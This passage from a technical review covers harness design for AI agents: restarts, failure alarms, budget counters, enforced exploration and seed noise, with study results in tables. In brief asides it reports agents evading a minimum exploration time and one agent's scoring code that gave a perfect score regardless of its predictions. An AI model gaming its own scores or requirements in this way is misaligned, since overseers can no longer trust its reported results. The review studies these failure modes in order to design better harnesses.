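| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ReAct | 60.1 | 56.1 | 84.3 | 57.8 |
| | ReflAct | 61.3 | 48.7 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| | Verify-Backtrack | 66.1 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 71.6 |

The loop came first in all twelve comparisons, but the margins varied widely. It more than tripled the weakest model's score on the harder AppWorld tasks, while GPT-4o's gain over ReAct on the normal ones was two tasks out of 168. The loop's extra calls also increased token use. With Qwen3.5-9B, it used about twice as many tokens per task as ReAct on the AppWorld challenge set and about two and a half times as many on ScienceWorld. Liu and colleagues did not test ReAct with the same number of tokens, for example by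 giving it a second attempt.

Removing either of the two kinds of model call lowered the score in every comparison, sometimes below that of plain ReAct. Without diagnosis, for example, GPT-4o solved 39.3% of the normal AppWorld tasks, compared with 48.8% for ReAct. A goal stack can therefore lower performance when the judgements that control it are incomplete or wrong, and the agent's own model makes all of those judgements.

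Most of the corrections supplied a missing step. On the AppWorld challenge set, the harness pushed a new goal in 65% to 94% of tasks, depending on the model, and backtracked in 8% to 27%. It also backtracked in a task from the normal set, in which the agent had to request $13 from a friend and failed twice to look her up. The diagnosis attributed the failures to the lookup goal, so the harness returned to the goal of requesting payment. The agent then read the documentation for payment requests and succeeded. This was a small change of approach, and the correct method was in the documentation. The tests did not include an agent whose approach produces small gains and no failures. Diagnosis would never run on such an agent, and the harness would backtrack only if the model judged that the goal no longer served the task.

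## When abandoning a run raises the chance of success

When a harness detects that an agent is stuck, it can ask for a new plan or end the attempt and restart the task. Restarting may be a mistake even when the current run will probably fail, because it gives up whatever chance that run still had and leaves the new attempt only the remaining budget.

### The value of a restart

Suppose the garden will accept only a classifier that scores at least 90%, and its agent has used nine of its 24 hours. Let c be the probability that the current run reaches 90% in the remaining 15 hours, and r the probability that a fresh attempt does. The harness should restart only if r is greater than c. If c is 10% and r is 5%, a prediction that the current run will fail has a 90% chance of being right, but restarting would halve the chance of success. The success rate of full 24-hour runs overestimates r, because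 a fresh attempt has to repeat the early work and has only 15 hours in total.

A harness rarely knows c for a particular run, so it relies on an alarm that makes mistakes. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work out what such an alarm is worth. Among the runs still going, let q be the share that would succeed if left alone. The alarm catches a share t of the runs that would fail and wrongly flags a share f of those that would succeed. Restarting a run that would have failed gains r on average, and restarting one that would have succeeded loses 1 − r. The overall change is therefore

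change in success rate = (1 − q) × t × r − q × f × (1 − r)

If 50 of 100 runs would succeed, an alarm that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes would stop 45 failing runs and 5 that would have succeeded.

| Success rate of a restart (r) | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | −5 points |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
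| 80% | 36 | 1 | +35 points |

With these numbers the formula reduces to 0.5r − 0.05. Jain and Vedam use the same case as a control and get the same three results. The alarm classifies 90 of the 100 runs correctly in every row, so a developer can't use its accuracy to decide whether to switch it on.

Restarts are harder to justify for a strong agent. If 90 of the 100 runs would succeed, the same alarm stops nine failing runs and nine that would have succeeded, so half of the 18 restarts must succeed to make up for the lost successes.

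Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found the same trade-off when a critic interrupts a run without ending it. Their critic either undid the agent's last action or warned it that it was likely to fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen failing run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time (guessing would give 50%). On HotPotQA, however, its interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% at best. They helped on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed without them. In a pilot there with Qwen-3-8B, they turned about 12% of failing runs into successes and about 56% of successful runs into failures, so they could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail (0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12)). About 89% did, and in the full test success rose by 2.8 percentage points.

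### Cutoffs and restart schedules

Under the simplest restart rule, the harness ends every attempt after a fixed number of model calls and starts again until the budget runs out, without trying to detect whether the agent is stuck. Jain and Vedam use two opposite cases to prove that no single cutoff is best for every task.

| How long the agent needs | One attempt of 30 calls | Three attempts of 10 calls |
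|---|---|---|
| Always 11 calls | 100% | 0% |
| 10 calls half of the time, otherwise it never finishes | 50% | 87.5% |

If every attempt would succeed on its eleventh call, a cutoff after ten calls ends each one just before it succeeds. If an attempt that hasn't succeeded by the tenth call never will, the cutoff loses nothing. The lack of success after ten calls isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

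Developers sometimes justify restarts with a theorem that Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published in 1993. It concerns algorithms that always succeed but take a random amount of time. As *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) summarises it, restarting at one fixed cutoff is optimal when the distribution of running times is known. When the distribution is unknown, the theorem gives a universal schedule of attempt lengths (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in some base unit). The schedule's expected running time is within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable with a known distribution. However, *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) notes that the schedule can be slower than not restarting at all, for example when the algorithm always takes the same time.

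Restarts work well on some search problems because a few unlucky runs take extremely long, but even there the gains can be modest. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019), a study of a SAT-solving program, reports an average speedup of about 1.4 using restart times estimated from observed running times.

The theorem guarantees little to an agent with a fixed budget. Some tasks may be beyond the agent however often it tries, and a bound on expected time does not give the chance of finishing within 30 calls. The agent also never succeeds if the base unit is so small that even the longest attempt in the schedule is too short for the task.

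### Jain and Vedam's experiments

Jain and Vedam tested these ideas in 194 runs on 19 issues from SWE-bench Verified, all in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A program outside the agent's workspace ran the hidden tests after every action, so the researchers knew at which call each run first succeeded. They used these records to calculate what different restart rules would have achieved.

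The first 70 runs covered seven issues, with five runs per issue for each of two models and up to 30 calls per run. GPT-5.6 Luna usually succeeded early, and stopping it after 16 calls to use the last 14 for a second attempt looked slightly better than one long attempt. The researchers applied the same cutoff to DeepSeek V4 Flash and to Luna on 12 further issues.

| Model and issues | One 30-call attempt | Cutoff at 16 calls | Difference |
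|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, first seven issues | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 |
| DeepSeek, same seven issues | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 |
| Luna, seven new issues | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Luna, five harder issues | 4% | 0% | −4 |

The DeepSeek agent often needed more than 16 calls, so the cutoff ended many runs that would have succeeded. The agent did even worse with Luby's schedule, solving nothing, because no version tested included a long enough attempt.

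Luna's gain came from a single failed run. By call 16, Luna had solved five of the seven issues in every run, and it never solved a sixth. On the remaining issue, four runs had succeeded by call nine and one was still going, and that one later failed. A fresh attempt at that issue would have succeeded four times out of five, which contributes

1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.0229

or the whole 2.29 points. The new issues couldn't repeat this. Luna solved the easier ones before the cutoff, and its only success on the harder ones came at call 23.

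Jain and Vedam also checked whether the data could support a restart decision on any individual issue. For each model and issue, they compared restarting with continuing at six points between calls 4 and 24, and accepted a preference only if the two confidence intervals did not overlap. None of the 103 comparisons with at least one run still going met this standard, mostly because the sample was small. With five runs per issue, a large difference can go undetected, and by this method it would take 90 straight failures to show that an agent's chance of success is below 10%.

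They then gave Luna 60 calls on four issues it had failed in all five earlier runs. It succeeded in one of 20 runs, at call 17, so the longer budget produced no late successes. Seventeen runs ended because the agent made three invalid tool calls in a row. Spending the leftover calls on a new attempt would have raised success from 5% to 9%. This kind of restart is easy to justify because the run that ended could no longer succeed.

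To test whether a confused conversation caused those invalid calls, they reset the context in 20 further runs and compared them with 20 ordinary runs. After three invalid calls, a new session started with the original issue and a summary of the changes so far. Invalid calls ended 90% of the ordinary runs but none of the reset runs, which all continued until the budget ran out. One ordinary run succeeded and no reset run did, while the average cost was 56.7% higher with resets. The new sessions inherited the old files, which may have kept them on the same wrong fix, as happened in SWE-Residual.

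These experiments cover one code library and mostly issues that Luna solved almost always or almost never, where a restart can help little. They therefore do not show that restarts rarely help in general. Jain and Vedam also did not test an alarm that reads what the agent is doing.

### Alarms that recognise hard tasks

A much larger study, *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), did test such alarms, using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents, with several attempts at many of the tasks. The researchers trained several kinds of alarm on the early part of each run and calculated what would happen if the harness restarted the flagged runs after 20,000 tokens. The original run and its replacement shared one token limit. With a limit of 75,000, the replacement has 55,000 tokens left, so it succeeds if it needs 50,000 but fails if it needs 60,000, although the same attempt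 would have succeeded from the start.

Continuing a run was better than restarting it in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, token limit and alarm threshold, meaning that its success rate was at least as high and its cost was no greater. Seven combinations were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by less than 0.01 points at a slightly higher cost. One agent with a limit of 75,000 tokens solved 28.7% of tasks when its runs continued, but only 20.7%, using more tokens, when the half of its runs that looked worst were restarted.

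The alarms failed because they did not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues found that their AUROC for this comparison was about 0.50 after 20,000 tokens, no better than guessing. Restarts triggered by the alarms sometimes beat random restarts, by up to 1.98 points, but almost entirely because they interrupted fewer runs on easy tasks.

An alarm can predict failure well without using any information from the run itself. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an agent solves one Django issue in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. An alarm that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but exactly 0.50 within each issue. Such an alarm is useful for deciding which tasks to attempt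 or how much money to spend on each. As a restart signal, it mostly flags hard tasks, where a fresh attempt will probably fail too. The researchers estimate that stopping runs early is worthwhile under a fixed budget only when the AUROC within a task reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. The early alarms they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

Partial work also has some value, so restarting needs a stronger justification. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut off small models' reasoning on maths problems, then compared continuing from that point with starting again, with the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine exact comparisons, though a restart with a larger budget usually did as well. All nine involved runs that were already close to a solution, so they provide little evidence about stuck runs.

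### FailFast-RestartSmart

The best evidence for restarts comes from a system that keeps some of the abandoned work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with two parts. One part, FailFast, is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that estimates whether a run will fail from the issue and the agent's last eight steps. Wang and colleagues trained it on the final outcomes of earlier runs and on how many required tests the code passed along the way.

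When FailFast raises an alarm, RestartSmart does the following:

1. It lets the agent continue until it has made its next edit and then gone five steps without another, so that it doesn't save half-finished changes.
2. It saves the changes and starts a new session with the original files, an empty context and a full new budget.
3. It gives the new agent a tool that can show, apply or remove the saved changes. They start switched off, and the prompt describes them as unverified.

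Wang and colleagues chose this over a written summary because they found that long summaries made the new agent stick to the old reasoning. The design also avoids a problem seen in SWE-Residual, where agents treated inherited files as nearly finished work.

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of problems without the system and 71.8% with it, when the alarm was set to allow wrongly stopping about 25% of successful runs. A clean restart after the same alarms reached only 66.8%. The reported rates explain the difference, since the alarm stopped about 39 of every 100 runs, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded.

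| After the alarm | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean restart | 4.6 | 4.4 | +0.2 points |
| Restart with the saved changes | 6.6 | 1.4 | +5.2 points |

Most of the improvement came from losing fewer good runs. The new agent could pick up working changes from a run that the alarm had stopped by mistake, so false alarms did much less harm. The system also helped Qwen3.5-9B by up to 4.0 points and Gemma4-31B by up to 3.0 points.

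These results don't contradict those of Srinivasan and colleagues, who made the replacement run share the original budget. Here every restart got a full budget, and the 5.2-point gain took 43.8% more tokens. The clean restart shows that a fresh budget alone was not enough. Wang and colleagues did not test whether spending the same extra tokens on independent attempts, with a rule for choosing among them, would have achieved more. The gain was measured on five runs of each of 100 test problems, so 5.2 points is 26 runs.

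An alarm that stops a run without restarting it saves tokens but does not raise the chance of success. At its strictest setting, FailFast cut Qwen3.6-27B's token use by 20.4%, but it also stopped about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

### EET

*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops runs early and never restarts them. It builds a library of short summaries of successful fixes from 207 other issues, then gives the agent the most similar summary for each new issue. After each code change or test run, the agent rates its confidence that the fix is complete, and the harness stops the run if the rating is high enough. For agents that write several candidate fixes, the harness also stops asking for more when the confidence in one is very high or very low.

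Guo and colleagues tested EET with three coding agents and two models on SWE-bench Verified. It cut costs by 19% to 55%, and the share of problems solved fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. In two of the six combinations the share rose by more than seven points, both with an agent that had solved less than half of the problems without EET.

Early stopping does not explain those higher scores. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of removing each part of EET on an agent that solved 66.2% of problems both with and without the full method. With early stopping but no summaries, the agent solved 10.4 percentage points fewer. With summaries but no early stopping, it solved 0.4 points more and cost slightly more than the original agent. Early stopping therefore saved money, but the summaries kept the success rate from falling. EET also stops many runs because the agent judges that it has finished,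 not because it is abandoning a failing approach.

### Tasks with a score

The coding experiments count each attempt as a success or a failure, so abandoning a run can lose everything it would have achieved. The garden's harness can still submit the old classifier after a restart, so restarting gives up only the further improvement the old run would have made, which is probably small after thirty nearly identical results. Keeping the old solution available makes the condition for restarting easier to meet, and Fork-and-Flush does something similar by keeping the best score from any branch. Restarting may still bring no gain, because the harness may choose the wrong solution at the end, as often happened in Brilliantov and colleagues' tests.

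## Budget reminders and instructions to keep exploring

A harness can show an agent how much of its budget remains, or tell it to keep working, and let it decide how to use the rest. Restart rules and early stops take that decision away from the agent. A reminder or instruction could make the agent use more of its budget, stop a run that will fail, or change its approach. Evaluations need to measure these effects separately, because an agent can spend all its remaining time on the same failing idea.

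### Why agents misjudge time and money

An agent has to guess how much time and money it has spent unless the harness inserts the figures into its context or the agent looks them up. The garden's agent reads the output of each training run, but unless the script prints the time, a two-minute run and a two-hour run can leave almost the same text in its context. The price of the agent's own calls to the model does not appear there by default.

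Letting agents look up their budgets is not enough, since the agents in the two main CRUX runs could do so and still left most of their credit unspent. A countdown might backfire with a model prone to context anxiety, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Budget Tracker

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a budget counter to agents that answer questions by searching the web. The agents had separate limits on search queries and on opening web pages. After every tool result, the harness inserts a short block showing how many uses of each tool the agent has used and has left, with an instruction to make the best use of them. The opening prompt also includes advice on how to use the budget at each stage.

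| Budget left | Searches per step | Pages per step | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | One query or page in total, and only if essential | | Answer, or admit there is no answer |

Without the counter, a larger budget barely changed how much the agent searched. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question when allowed 30 and 14.2 when allowed 100. It stopped because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck.

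The next table compares agents with and without the tracker under the same limits. BrowseComp contains questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and the τ²-bench tasks are customer-service conversations for a shop.

| Test and model | Limit | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 per tool | 12.2% | 14.0% |
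| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 calls | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 calls | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 calls | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 calls | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The tracker improved accuracy in all nine comparisons on web search (three models on three sets of questions), but only by 1.0 to 2.6 points, and some of these gains are within the variation between runs. With ten uses per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker matched the accuracy of the plain agent with 100 uses per tool, at about two thirds of the cost.

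The much larger gain on SWE-bench Verified probably came from submitting a fix before running out of calls. The plain agent used 46 of its 50 allowed calls on average, and ten more calls raised its score from 36.8% to 53.2%, so the limit seems to have cut off many runs before the agent submitted a fix. An agent that knows it has five calls left can submit what it has. Liu and colleagues do not count the runs that were cut off, so this is an inference, but it fits the smaller gain at 70 calls.

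Agents with the tracker did not use up their budgets. On τ²-bench, the agent with a limit of 50 calls made 6.8 per task with the tracker and 6.6 without it. The agents always received the counter and the advice on using the budget together, so the results can't separate their effects.

### Estimating the remaining cost

A counter shows an agent how much of its budget is left, but not how much the rest of the task will use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* whether models can estimate this. They recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, then replayed each run to the model that produced it. After every turn, they asked the model how many more tokens it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound, or declare that it could no longer succeed within the budget.

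If the true remaining cost falls outside the bounds, the estimate scores zero. Otherwise

score = 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true remaining cost

with a minimum of zero. If a run needs 1,000 more tokens, an estimate of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, and an estimate of 1,100 to 1,300 scores nothing.

The tasks were Sokoban puzzles, questions that require searching, SWE-bench issues, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating, with a correlation of about 0.35. The paper describes this in one place as a correlation with the accuracy of the bounds and in another as a correlation with the prediction of success or failure. The warehouse has no success rate, so the correlation can include at most 15 combinations of model and task, too few to rule out chance. Still, a model can do better on a task and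 be worse at estimating. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 answered more correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its bounds contained the true value less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

On every task, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of their warnings came in the last fifth of the run.

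Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the harness ended each run the first time the model declared it impossible.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | Wrong "impossible" answers during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 46% | 4.9% |
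| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 37% | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings apply only to failed runs, and they leave out the cost of asking for an estimate after every turn.

The savings also look too large for warnings that come so late. The warehouse task, where they were among the largest, may be one reason. The researchers created its failures by pairing a recorded run with a cash target or budget that the run did not meet, and some of these pairings may have had no chance of success from the start. On the search questions, where runs are short, the rule saved almost nothing.

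Training improved the estimates unevenly. Lin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Sokoban with examples of correct estimates, and its accuracy at predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The starting accuracy was below the 50% that guessing would give on their evenly split test set, so part of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The share of bounds that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after further reinforcement learning. When trained by reinforcement learning without the examples, the model declared every task impossible or gave malformed answers. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their reward.

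In these experiments, a model learned to judge a recorded run, and its judgement affected the run only by ending it. Whether an agent with better estimates would plan differently is untested.

### Training agents to work within a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained the agent itself, using Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld's simulated phone apps. Each training run had a random budget of steps, tokens or API calls, and the harness showed the agent its total and remaining budget at every turn.

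Before this training, the agents did poorly even though they could see the budget. With 36 steps, the larger model solved 37% of tasks in time and the smaller one 19%. There was no version without the budget display, so these figures don't show whether the display helped. Training that rewarded only success improved the results, but the agents then used about the same amount whatever their budget.

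The researchers therefore compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. The table shows three of them for a budget of 30 steps.

| Outcome | Gate | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in 25 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed in 25 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved in 45 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Failed in 45 steps | 0 | −1 | −0.46 |

Under Gate-Neg, an agent close to a solution at step 29 scores higher by giving up than by solving the task at step 31. Agents trained this way generally stayed within budget most often but solved somewhat fewer tasks. Averaged over all the experiments, their success rate was 6.0 points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate and 3.8 for Sigmoid-Gate. The smallest gap was 2.9 points, for a reward called Dual, which penalises both how often the agent overspends and by how much.

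Ending each training run at the limit gave results 7.6 points worse than Gate. Gate lets the agent continue past the limit, so training can discourage the actions it takes there.

Agents trained with the better rewards also combined more calls when they had fewer steps, making about 1.9 API calls per step with a budget of ten steps and about 1.5 with 32. Agents trained only on success made about one call per step at any budget. All the agents were given the same advice to combine calls, so the better rewards seem to have taught agents to follow it when steps were scarce. The gains carried over to budgets and tasks outside the training set, but most comparisons used a single training seed, and both models are small.

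### Loops that refuse an early stop

A harness can also reject the agent's decision to finish. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the harness responded to each proposed answer with a message that budget remained and that the agent should consult other sources, until the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row. Accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off, but with the tracker added, it kept rising past that point.

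In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) built a stricter loop for research tasks. A monitoring program starts the agent and watches its terminal. When the agent reaches a decision point or goes idle, the program sends a summary of the evidence to a separate language model, which judges whether the work meets the task's conditions. If it doesn't, the program sends the agent a new instruction and reopens the run. An instruction in the opening prompt has no such enforcement once the agent has stopped.

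The researchers tested the loop on a computer model of the world's ecosystems, where the agent had to find a better formula for how much land burns. With a detailed prompt alone, the agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible after one shallow pass. The researchers then added a paragraph of instructions to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The agent combined several mechanisms sooner, but it still stopped after one pass and the best results did not improve.

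The loop did make the agent search longer. In one run, it rejected work that looked finished and made the agent try untested combinations. In another, it kept the agent from stopping at a formula whose score was within noise of the starting one. In the first run, the agent still kept the original formula after the longer search, which may have been the right answer because the permitted inputs left out causes of fire such as lightning and human ignition. One of the strongest formulas came from a run without the loop. Srinivasan and Paragiri describe a handful of runs and give no averages, so their evidence shows that a loop can force more work but not that the extra work is usually worthwhile.

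### Minimum time on one direction

An agent can easily evade a minimum exploration time if it or its helpers can decide that it has explored enough, as happened in the CRUX study. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, assigned enforcement to another agent. Their environment, Station, contains six agents that choose their own research directions and share results. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent takes one turn per tick.

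Two mechanisms discourage the agents from dropping hard questions for easier ones:

- Each agent submits a proposal to a Supervisor agent and commits to its direction for a fixed number of ticks. The Supervisor allows a change only in exceptional cases, such as when an essential software package is unavailable.
- Every 50 ticks, each agent must stop and assess whether its work is new and important, and whether it is giving up on a direction too soon. GPT-5.5 writes these assessments even for agents that run on other models.

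Du and Chung gave the agents research questions from published papers and counted how many of the papers' findings the agents rediscovered. On a question about whether a game-playing network forms plans, the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings with both forced commitment and assessments, and 57.9% with neither. The average project lasted 67.0 ticks with the two mechanisms and 55.5 without them. Each figure comes from three runs. Because the researchers removed both mechanisms together, the gain could come from either one or from the combination.

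This remedy is meant to stop agents from abandoning an approach too early, but it could easily keep them stuck on a failing one. One of the original paper's authors rated the 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5. An agent held to one of these low-rated proposals spends its time on a question of little interest. In Station, the other five agents can still make progress, but an agent working alone would lose the whole period.

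### Whether reminders change the approach

The studies measured spending, early stopping and final scores, but rarely whether the agent tried a different idea. Station describes one agent that did. It had been studying how the game-playing network tracks walls and corridors, which has little to do with planning. After an assessment pointed this out, the agent applied the same analysis to the movable boxes and returned to the main question. In 71.7% of cases, though, agents followed an assessment with experiments that deepened or checked their existing direction.

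BATS, a larger system that Liu and colleagues built around their tracker, is the most direct attempt to link the budget to a change of approach. When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against each condition in the question and considers the remaining budget. It then accepts the answer, continues on the same path, or abandons the path. It abandons the path if the reasoning has a basic flaw, if searches have repeatedly failed, or if too little budget remains to repair the current plan. A summary of what failed then replaces the old history.

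On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 24.6% of questions correctly with BATS and 12.6% as a plain agent, under the same limits. BATS cost about $1.10 per question, though, and the plain agent about 10 cents, so a majority vote over several plain runs is a fairer comparison. On the Chinese version of the test, BATS reached 37% for about $0.23 per question, while the vote cost more than twice as much for a similar score. Researchers have compared few other remedies with independent attempts at a similar cost.

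In a version of the agent that stopped at the first accepted answer, removing the check lowered accuracy on BrowseComp from 18.7% to 15.4%. But the check also decides when an answer is good enough, so the drop doesn't measure how much abandoning a path helps. A test of whether budget reminders get agents to leave a failing approach would have to count how many different methods the agent tries, because an agent told that 15 hours remain could simply try thirty more learning rates.

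## Noisy results as the signal to continue or abandon

Whether an agent should try thirty more learning rates depends on the results of the first thirty, and machine-learning scores are noisy. The same training script can score 84.1% on one run and 84.9% on the next. Both scores are external feedback, but an agent that trusts a single score can drop a good method or keep a worse one that scored well by chance.

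### Why scores move

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training photographs. Changing the seed changes the score even if the method stays the same. The standard deviation of these scores is roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average over many seeds. The examples below assume a standard deviation of 0.6 points and scores that follow a bell curve.

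A small validation set adds noise because it is only a sample. When two classifiers label the same photographs, only the photographs that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the resulting uncertainty:

standard deviation of the measured difference = √((q − Δ²) / n)

Here q is the share of items on which exactly one version is right, Δ is the true difference in accuracy, and n is the number of items. If exactly one of two garden classifiers is right on 10% of 5,000 photographs, and their accuracy is nearly equal, the standard deviation of the measured difference is √(0.1 / 5,000), or about 0.45 percentage points. With 500 photographs it is 1.4 points.

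Short training runs cause a different problem. The pretrained network that scored 76% after ten minutes would probably score about the same with another seed, so repeating the run would not help. The score is low because training has barely started, and only a longer run can show how good the network becomes.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept an idea after it worsened the validation score. In a Kaggle competition on magnetic interactions between atoms, the agent gave its network an additional quantity to predict, and the score got worse. It then saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of an available nine hours and that the network was still improving. It trained a larger network for longer and reached a bronze medal, and later a gold. A rule that reverts every change that worsens the score would have discarded the idea. However,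 the agent changed the network's size and training time together, so the result doesn't show how much the additional quantity helped.

### How a better method loses a comparison

Suppose a new method is truly better than the current one by 0.5 points, and the agent runs each once. Both scores are noisy, so the standard deviation of their difference is

√(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85

The true difference is only 0.59 of these standard deviations, so the better method scores lower in about 28% of such comparisons. Averaging each method over k seeds divides the standard deviation by √k.

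| Seeds per method | Better method looks worse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 3% |

An agent that drops a method after it loses a one-seed comparison would therefore abandon this one prematurely more than a quarter of the time. The CRUX agents rejected hypotheses on similarly weak tests.

### How a lucky variant wins

If the agent tries 20 equally good variants, the best one will score on average about 1.1 points above the mean by chance alone, because the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With 30 variants, the gap is about 1.2 points. The garden's agent raised its score from 84.1% to 84.6% over 30 learning rates, and noise of this size could easily explain the whole gain.

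The lucky score then becomes the one to beat. A method that is truly 0.5 points better would beat a record inflated by 1.1 points in only about 15% of single runs, so one lucky result can make an agent reject better methods and stay with its current one.

Research agents often keep a change if its result beats the current best and revert it otherwise. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop that does this one experiment at a time, and *Rehearse* (2026) presents a similar rule as the standard loop for such agents. Noise can affect both these decisions and the agent's notes. In *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a model compares each new solution with the best earlier one, attributes the difference in score to a code change, and records this as a lesson. If the difference is due to luck, the lesson is false, and the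 agent may apply it elsewhere.

These descriptions give the decision rules but not how often the rules lead to a wrong choice. That rate would depend on the size of the noise and how much the agent's ideas differ in quality.

### Noise measured in agents' runs

Results from complete runs of the same agent vary more on some tasks than on others. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of several scientific benchmarks. On Mars-Bench, the four improvements ranged from 44.3% to 47.6%, so any single run would have shown a similar gain. On ATAT, they were 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9% and −0.3%, so a single run could suggest either a small gain or a small loss.

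Hambardzumyan and colleagues found similar variation on 30 MLE-bench tasks. After 24 hours, their agent beat an average of 72% of human entries in a competition on detecting contact between American football players, but they report an interval of 26% to 95% over three runs. In a competition on identifying authors, the interval is 97% to 98%. An agent therefore can't rely on a noise estimate from another task.

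They also tested how much unreliable scores harm a search. In one version, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the other, the harness split the labelled data once, hid the validation labels, and scored every solution. It used 10% of the data to guide the search and another 10% only to choose the final solution. The table shows the average percentage of human entries the agents beat.

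| Who scores the solutions | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents, on their own splits | 43.4% | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| The harness, on fixed hidden splits | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

When the agents reported their own scores, they gained nothing from the last two days. Earlier researchers had blamed such stagnation on overfitting to quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it to inconsistent scoring, because choosing the final solution with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as using untouched data.

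Some of what is called noise is caused by bugs. In one competition, an agent's scoring code compared text labels with numbers, and the library returned a perfect score regardless of the predictions. A harness that keeps the best score would have kept this solution indefinitely. Repeating the run with other seeds would give the same perfect score, so the remedy is to remove scoring from the agent's control.

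Fixed hidden scoring helped less in tests by Brilliantov and colleagues, who tried to reduce the selection gap. This gap is the difference in hidden test score between the best solution produced and the one chosen by validation score. Their agents worked in independent sessions totaling 12 hours per task.

| Setup | Chosen solution | Best solution produced | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | 62.6% | 68.0% | 5.4 points |
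| Strict instructions on validation | 63.7% | 67.6% | 3.8 points |
| All sessions start from one shared baseline | 61.2% | 63.3% | 2.0 points |
| Hidden validation data from the harness | 61.6% | 66.0% | 4.5 points |

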